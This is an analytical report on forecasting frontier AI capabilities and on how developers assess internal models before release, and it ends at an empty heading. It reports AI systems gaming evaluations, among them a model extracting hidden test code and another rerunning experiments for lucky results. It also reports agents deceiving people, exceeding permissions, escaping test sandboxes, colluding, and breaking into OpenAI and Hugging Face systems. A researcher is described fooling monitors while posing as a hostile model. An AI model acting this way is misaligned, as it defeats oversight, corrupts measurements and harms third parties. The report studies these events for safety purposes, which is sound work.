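METR's original estimate, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that horizons doubled about every seven months. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 has barely changed. But the estimates for more recent years are much faster, and they became faster again in January 2026 when METR changed its tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports:

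| Models from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over seven months, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 2.1x, unchanged |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 2.4x to 3.1x |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 3.9x to 5.3x |

Applying the fastest of these rates to METR's starting point of 2 hours 42 minutes gives a central projection of about 14 hours, which is higher than METR's upper bound. A forecaster who preferred recent data would have made a very different, and less accurate, forecast of OpenAI's next six months.

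Part of the change in January came from the new tasks, which METR thinks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so give a slightly different trend. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human completion times, and METR's staff estimated the rest. In his note, Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if those estimates are consistently too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error would have little effect on a seven-year trend, because task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000. It matters far more over a year or two, when most of the new evidence comes from the longest tasks.

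Critics disagree about how much the data can show. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that the measurements are too noisy over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the two models' confidence intervals overlapped substantially. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the newer data. The curves match past results about equally well but diverge sharply after that.

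Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves in a way closer to what a release decision needs. In April 2026 it compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date and predicted the capability of later models, then added one more observation, refitted the curve and predicted again. The main score was the average size of the errors over the following six months, the same period as in METR's forecast.

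Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's horizon, Epoch AI's own capability index and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line for that measure means steady doubling. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

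The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. This is only partly reassuring about research automation, because much of AI research is programming, although deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to check automatically.

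OpenAI's slow growth and the industry's faster growth can both be real. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) describes a similar pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. The same can happen with time horizons when a faster-improving developer takes the lead. A developer that uses the industry's trend to forecast its own next model may then predict too long a time horizon, as OpenAI would have done in November 2025, or too short a one if it is the developer improving faster.

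### Trend breaks and the record of forecasters

METR's forecast excluded trend breaks like the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed both the jump and the faster growth after it. More recently, Anthropic's measured models moved well ahead while OpenAI's stayed flat. This may be a second break, limited to one developer.

People who forecast by judgement have struggled too. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she made predictions for 2026 in mid-January and within weeks found the ones about software engineering much too conservative. In February, respondents to an informal Twitter poll guessed that Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 7.9 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex one of 8.7 hours. METR then measured about 12 hours and 6.5 hours, so the respondents were also wrong about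 whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead.

Cotra's experience is a reason to be wary of low forecasts, but it doesn't mean a developer should simply choose the fastest available trend. METR's projection for OpenAI extended several years of data and then took a high percentile. It would have been less accurate if METR had raised its central estimate to allow for other people's caution.

Progress can also fall below the trend. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the recent pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning becomes harder to expand as it takes up more of a company's computing power. When it uses 1% of the total, the company can multiply it by 50 and need only about half again as much computing power overall. Once it uses 50%, doubling it requires about the same increase. The argument is plausible and fits the flat scores of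 OpenAI's models in early 2026, but so far it doesn't fit Anthropic's acceleration.

Longer forecasts are much more sensitive to such disagreements. Kwa thinks horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since a fully general AI would have no limit on the length of task it could complete. One prominent model of AI timelines has a setting for how much faster, and changing only that setting moves the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A six-month forecast largely avoids this problem because there isn't time for many doublings.

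### What a release decision can use

A projection like METR's can support a release decision for a limited time. METR concluded that OpenAI's development over the next six months carried very little risk from research automation or rogue replication if the trend held. OpenAI could reasonably have relied on this when it released Codex-Max in November 2025, but not for a model it started building in June 2026, because METR had made no claim about that period. If the horizon reached the projection's upper bound in April, it would pass the 20-hour ceiling about ten weeks later with a four-month doubling time, or four months later with a seven-month one. A developer that relies on a forecast should therefore publish an expiry date with it, and replace it early if a new model scores above the projected range.

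The 97.5% figure overstates the probability that the developer is safe, because it leaves out trend breaks. One crude way to include them is to count past ones. Since the start of 2023 there has been one across the industry, with reasoning models, and arguably one at Anthropic alone. One break in almost four years suggests about a 12% chance of another in any six months, and two suggest about 23%. If a third of such breaks were large enough to carry a developer past the dangerous level, they would add between 4 and 8 percentage points to the chance of crossing it.

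In the earlier example, where acting too late was nine times as bad as acting too early, the developer could wait only if trend breaks added less than about 7.5 points. This estimate ranges from below that threshold to above it, so the decision would depend on a count of two events and a guess about their size, however carefully METR had fitted the trend.

The developer can improve on that guess because it has information missing from the public data, such as how large its next training run will be and whether a new method has done surprisingly well in small experiments. OpenAI's assurance that Codex-Max fitted the growth in effective compute was about a model it had already trained. A statement about the next run, such as whether OpenAI planned to increase its computing power faster than in the past, would be more useful for a forecast. METR said it hoped to use developers' plans in this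 way and to set up systems that would catch trend breaks early. Sharing those plans with an outside evaluator also makes it harder for the company to choose convenient assumptions unnoticed.

Even an accurate projection of this kind doesn't cover some risks. METR didn't assess whether Codex-Max was aligned, whether criminals could misuse it, or whether it might sabotage work inside OpenAI more generally. Sabotage is the most problematic omission because it can require less autonomy than either danger METR did assess, so a model could become capable of it while still well below the 20-hour ceiling.

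METR has since come to prefer assessing a whole company periodically to assessing a single model at release. In early 2026 it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it no longer had to guess how far ahead of the public models they were. It could then put an upper limit on the risk at that time without the caveats its earlier work had needed. But it still had to forecast future risk, and warned that more robust rogue operations would become substantially more plausible within months.

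## What to do when the tests stop measuring

A verdict on the current model requires tests that it fails and a dangerous model would pass, while a forecast requires scores that keep rising as models improve. Once models pass nearly every task, or cheat on the ones they find hard, the tests provide little evidence for either. Both problems arose with METR's time horizon within seven weeks in 2026.

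### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public measurements. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long. Solving one more or one fewer of them changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, so a little luck could change the estimate substantially.

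The result is still useful as a lower limit. In the earlier example, where danger began at 40 hours and horizons doubled every four months, the early-warning threshold was 8.4 hours. The bottom of the Mythos interval is just above that, so a developer with such a threshold would know that it had to act. It would not know whether the model was already dangerous, because 40 hours lies inside the interval. Judging whether the current model is dangerous requires an upper limit on what it can do, so saturation affects that judgment first. It makes forecasts less reliable later, when several models in a row score "at least 16 hours" and the trend seems to stop.

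GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its estimate was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

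METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and 270 hours or more with it counted as success. The gap is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Neither rule is clearly right, because the first assumes that Sol could not have done the work honestly and the second assumes that finding an exploit is as good as doing the work.

METR still judged, from its other evidence, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught the misconduct in internal use and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable,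 but it is awkward for a developer, because frequent cheating spoils the measurement and rare cheating could mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides its cheating. METR says evaluators cannot determine which from a test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the internal agents at four companies using many kinds of evidence rather than one number. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), staff drew on six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. They also considered "noteworthy absences of evidence". This method is slower and produces no trend line, but a flaw in one benchmark is less likely to overturn the conclusion.

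### Asking the staff

Anthropic had begun to run out of informative tests by February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the test's designer had chosen to represent an entry-level researcher. That test could therefore no longer rule out entry-level research ability, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

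The survey asked whether it was more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools and supporting software could let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought so. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR saw the survey questions and concluded in May that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer. A developer that acts when the chance exceeds 10%, as in the earlier example, could not learn from this survey whether its staff put the chance above or below 10%.

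Five of the 16 had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with the people who gave alarming answers can hardly make the result more alarming.

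The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safeguard level it was meant to rule in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the small sample a minor problem. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as its trial with software developers had shown.

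METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked about replacing researchers, when research could speed up enormously before AI replaced anyone. In METR's example, AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. If choosing the direction takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does everything else almost instantly, the same team could work up to ten times as fast, provided it had enough computing power. Every researcher would still have a job, and people surveyed could still answer that AI couldn't replace them. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

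METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one person had not directly answered the question, and would describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Those changes addressed two of METR's criticisms, but not its criticisms of the 50% option, the leading wording or the argument about partial automation. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but, to its credit, allowed publication without redactions.

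In April, after METR had shared its draft criticisms, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that talking further with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had with Opus 4.6, but this time it left the answers alone, which made the survey more informative to outsiders.

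### From productivity to progress

A company can also survey its staff about how much faster they work with a model. In February, the 16 staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes a mean of 152% from the same survey. A single answer of 700% would account for 44 of those 152 percentage points, so the mean depends heavily on whether that one answer is accurate.

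For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean productivity gain of about four times, compared with no AI help. It argued that this did not amount to a doubling of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to try their ideas at scale. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company can tell what "four times" means. It could mean that employees get as much done as if they worked four times as many hours, or that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, since people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times in the first sense.

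Redwood also offers a rough formula for converting a labour speed-up into faster AI progress. It assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If s is the labour speed-up and a is the weight of labour, as opposed to computing power, in algorithmic research, then

speed of progress = (2/3) × s^a + 1/3

Redwood's best guess for a is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

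| Weight of labour (a) | Speed of progress if staff are 4 times faster | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The same survey answer could therefore mean that a company is well short of a doubling or slightly past it. Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to be about 40 times faster, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.25, below Redwood's range. Anthropic may have a good reason for such a low weight, or it may doubt that its survey measured real productivity. Redwood asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have a third party review it.

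Better surveys would help. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. Redwood would rather hear from a few employees who understand exactly what the question means, and would ideally have outsiders question them. Large samples are feasible, since METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. But Redwood seems right for this purpose, because a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share.

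Code output can be measured without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

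Even good code has a limited effect on research. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the engineer would work only 1.7 times as fast. The 80% figure is also close to saturation, since it can't go above 100% however much the models improve.

### Expert judgement

Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below its research-automation threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to show to others.

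Anthropic described particular failures to give outsiders some idea of the model's shortcomings. While writing a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors that the user had to catch, despite two requests to check the facts. In another case, after optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. These are strange mistakes for a good researcher to make. But Anthropic selected the examples, and a handful of failures doesn't show how often the model fails or how often a junior employee would.

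Judgement can also correct other evidence. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. When the company investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or that the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. A survey taken in those weeks might have recorded these contributions as breakthroughs. Anthropic admits a selection bias, because it investigated the positive claims and would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed.

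A developer can turn some of this judgement into a new test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did this in August with CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

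Scores on CoBench still have room to rise, unlike scores on the older tests. About three more gains as large as the one from Mythos Preview to Model 2 would take a model to 85%, so the test could also be used for forecasting. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic removed the problems that model was good at. The 85% mark is also another expert judgement, though Anthropic set it before any model reached it.

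### The slope of a capability index

When single tests saturate, a developer can combine many of them and watch how fast the total rises. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview, using its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. It includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. The calculation uses item response theory, a method from exam design that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a simple version, a model of ability A succeeds on a task of difficulty D with probability

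1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)))

A model doesn't have to take every test, so the index can continue as old tests drop out and new ones arrive. But the index still needs some hard tasks. When a task's difficulty matches the model's ability, one extra point of ability raises the success rate from 50% to 73%. When the model is four points above the task, the same gain raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

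To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the models that set a new company record and chooses a break date. It fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index has been rising twice as fast since the break.

Suppose a company's record-setting models have these invented scores:

| Model | Month of release | Index score |
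|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 6 | 106 |
| C | 12 | 112 |
| D | 15 | 116 |
| E | 18 | 124 |

For simplicity, the slopes here are those of two straight lines, one from the first model to the break and one from the break to the latest model. With the break at C, the index rises 12 points in the first 12 months and 12 points in the next six, so the ratio of the second slope to the first is 2. The company also has an unreleased model, F, which its staff start using in month 21. The table below gives the ratio without F, with F scoring 125.5, and with F scoring 134.

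| Break at | Released models only | F scores 125.5 | F scores 134 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| D | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

If the company treats a ratio of 2 as its threshold, the ratio for the released models falls below, on or above it depending on where the break is placed. With a late break, the ratio is also very sensitive to error, because the second slope depends on so few models. If E's true score were four points lower, the ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.25, and if it were four points higher, the ratio would rise to 3.75.

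Adding the unreleased model, F, can raise or lower the ratios, depending on its score. If F scores 125.5, every ratio falls below 2. If it scores 134, all three ratios rise and two exceed 2. The lower-scoring version resembles Anthropic's Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's index, although its gain on CoBench was much larger. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work, without a broad range of general skills. If so, adding such a model could hide acceleration in AI research itself. A developer should report the ratio with and without its internal models, and date each internal model from when staff first used it.

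Anthropic calculated the ratio for Mythos Preview using each of the three preceding models as the break, and the results ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Publishing all three ratios was better than choosing one. Anthropic also recalculated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Choosing the break dates before seeing the new score would be a further safeguard. The method matters beyond this model because METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's acceleration, published in November, also came from a capability index.

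Converting the ratio into other measures adds more error. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, assumed that time horizons would rise in step with the index and estimated a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, above the upper end of METR's interval, 55 hours. METR's tasks are too short to rule out 87 hours, but the estimate is a poor basis for a release decision.

A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic's threshold concerns only acceleration that comes from AI, and the company credited the Mythos gains to human research after interviewing the people involved. It added that any help from AI would have come from earlier models, not the one under review. Redwood considers this argument backward, since a stronger model should speed up research even more. A steady slope is more reassuring, and Anthropic uses it to rule out AI-driven acceleration. But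 AI could still be making up for research that has become harder, because the index would show only the net result.

### Who should have to make the case?

Suppose the trend suggests a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. A good test might be one that 95% of dangerous models would pass but only 10% of safe ones. If the model fails it, the chance drops to about 0.3%. If the test is saturated, so that 99% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones would pass, a pass only raises the chance to 5.2%. The verdict then depends almost entirely on the original 5% from the trend. A developer that claims to judge only the present model after its tests have saturated is therefore implicitly relying on a forecast.

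This makes it hard to justify putting the whole burden of proof on critics who predict danger. The developer has the model and the records of its use, and it can pay for better tests. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would benefit from letting its tests become uninformative.

An unlimited burden of proof on the developer would be unreasonable too. Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, and a critic can always think of one more to test. People accept weaker evidence, as METR did when it gave weight to the lack of alarming reports about Opus 4.6. But that evidence took months of public use to accumulate, and a developer won't have it before release or for a model it uses only internally.

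The burden of proof should probably depend on the cost of the proposed action. With the costs used earlier, early security work is worthwhile when the chance is above about 1%. At 5%, the developer should therefore have to show why the work is unnecessary. A more expensive step, such as withholding a product, might require 10%, and anyone who wants that step should have to say which ability they expect and why the trend suggests it. Anthropic accepted roughly this division in 2025, when it strengthened its biology safeguards without claiming to have proved the danger.

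Someone independent needs to check the evidence, whoever carries the burden. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which concerns chemical and biological risk, agrees with Anthropic's verdict but calls for independent verification because the company relied largely on subjective evidence. It proposes giving an outside assessor all the non-public data behind the decision and answers to follow-up questions. METR had some of this access when it reviewed the February report, and learned about the miscounted survey answer only through private correspondence with Anthropic.

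## Covering models used inside the company before release

Even a well-checked release decision can come too late, because the developer's staff may already have been using the model for weeks. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it. In that time a model can write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successor. If it doubled the pace of research, the company would gain six extra weeks of progress before the announcement, and withholding the model from customers would not undo that.

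Companies are also giving internal models more of this work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal code with AI grew a hundredfold in six months. A model doing this work could subtly distort research, for instance by hiding an inconvenient result or steering staff towards an approach that won't work. People would struggle to notice, since nobody knows in advance what an experiment should show.

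A release decision may also concern a safer version of the model than the one used inside the company. Researchers often test versions without the guardrails customers get, because refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of whether a model attacks the systems around it during a hacking exercise. In that test, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

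### How far ahead the internal models are

The time between internal use and release varies a lot, and some internal models never reach the public:

| Model | What the developer was doing with it | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use for at least six weeks | Announced in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's long-running research model | Internal use by May 2026 | None by late July |
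| OpenAI's "Internal Model 1" | Training and tests between May and July 2026 | Never planned |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Heavy staff use by mid-August 2026 | None by then |
| OpenAI's Astra | Internal tests by early August 2026 | September 2026 |

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on August 14, along with a weaker unreleased model called Model 1. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), researchers were using Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

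Anthropic's periodic Risk Report covered Model 2, which a developer that reported only on releases would have left out. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. It attributed the change to cyberattacks that its models had carried out during internal tests, including at least one by an unreleased model.

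METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the broadest outside review of internal models. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

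The evidence on motive was mixed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which roughly correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is reassuring only as long as models need to reason in readable text to do hard things, which METR found was still true of the most advanced ones.

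The terms of the pilot limit how far outsiders can rely on METR's conclusion that internal agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but not a robust one. A company could withdraw any time before it approved the use of its private information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. Companies could also redact private information, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, no company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier evaluations. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell which one posed the greatest risk.

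### OpenAI's incidents of July 2026

On consecutive days, OpenAI disclosed two incidents with unreleased models. The first, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to share some results only inside the company, but it got past restrictions and posted them publicly. OpenAI paused access after seeing several failures of this kind that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

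OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, and afterwards restored limited access. It had no legal duty to withdraw the model, and the case shows that limited internal use can work as a further test. But Transformer calculates that the public learned of the posting at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after OpenAI had celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

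The second incident was much more serious. During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment, coordinated with one another without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised communication and internet access by an agent |
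| July 5 | Staff open a security incident after an outage, without understanding the wider problem |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the intrusion |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

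OpenAI told the public quickly once it understood what had happened, but about eight weeks had passed between the first observation and the alert that led to the investigation. The people who responded to the outage on July 5 did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before deployment.

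The model most responsible was Internal Model 1, a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a "pre-release model". A week later, the company clarified that it had never intended to release the model and had since deactivated it. A rule requiring a verdict only at release would therefore never have applied to it.

OpenAI's safety policy had a similar gap, because it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. No model received that rating until Astra did after the incident, so in July the policy did not require safeguards for models that staff were only training or testing. OpenAI did monitor many of its internal models, but it concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs because it wrongly predicted that these would be the riskiest uses, and its monitors were not running on the tests where the trouble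 occurred.

OpenAI has since begun to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also isolated its test environments more strictly and written clearer rules about who can stop a run. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28 and reported this a few days later.

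It is unclear how much of this the incident caused. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's test results had given it a separate reason to act.

OpenAI has some evidence that its new monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, the system alerted staff roughly 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

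An incident on September 20 is a better test. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then halted training and tests of its most capable models for 11 days. So OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape, but after two months of work on isolation it still could not reliably prevent one.

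### Where each company's assessment falls

The table shows what each developer commits to doing at each stage from a model's training to its release. OpenAI's column describes its practice as of November 2026.

| Stage | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Explains decisions to continue development in periodic Risk Reports | Assesses partly trained versions "as appropriate" | Monitors reinforcement learning that involves tools |
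| Before staff get access | No published analysis required | Review, if the planned use is high-risk and the model has reached a relevant level | Safety review |
| During staff use | Analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is much riskier, and a Risk Report every three to six months | Periodic assessment of misalignment risk, if the model has reached the stealth level | Monitoring of internal deployments that use tools |
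| Before release | Sign-off by the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Full capability assessment | Second safety review |

Anthropic's policy allows the most time between first use and publication. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so there may well be an internal review before staff get a model, but Anthropic does not promise to publish one. The 30-day deadline runs from the company's own determination. If staff use a model for six weeks before release, Anthropic has to make that determination within the first 12 days for the deadline to fall before the release, and a careful assessment could easily take longer.

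OpenAI acted much faster with Astra. It concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability and announced this the next day. OpenAI's short notice is no substitute for an analysis of the risk, but Anthropic could announce its determination at once and still publish the analysis within the 30 days.

Two features of Anthropic's policy help with internal models. Anthropic compares each model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so a series of small improvements can add up to a significant one. In each Risk Report, it must also review its internal deployments since the last report, explain how it decided on them, and judge whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This review can't prevent a bad decision, but it may make staff more careful about the next one.

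Google's framework requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a research-automation or stealth level, but it doesn't guarantee that Google will have tested the model by then to know whether it has reached that level. The full capability assessment is due only before the first external deployment. Google may usually test much earlier, since it describes risk management throughout development.

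The framework also treats hacking mainly as something outsiders might use a model to do. When a model reaches the critical level for cyber capability, Google requires safeguards on its use for external deployment but not for internal deployment, and it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. In OpenAI's July incident, models with strong hacking skills used them in pursuit of a test score, without any malicious employee involved. A Google model with the same skills would need a review before high-risk internal use only if it had also reached the stealth level or a research-automation level. Google could close this gap by adding its cyber level to those that trigger the review.

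OpenAI now has the fullest coverage of the three. It contains models in isolated environments during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use. Internal use is riskier in some ways, because staff can let a model use the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. IT之家 also reports a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

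OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these training guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, which the November reviews do. Most of this is only a few months old, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines when it published them.

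### What the law requires

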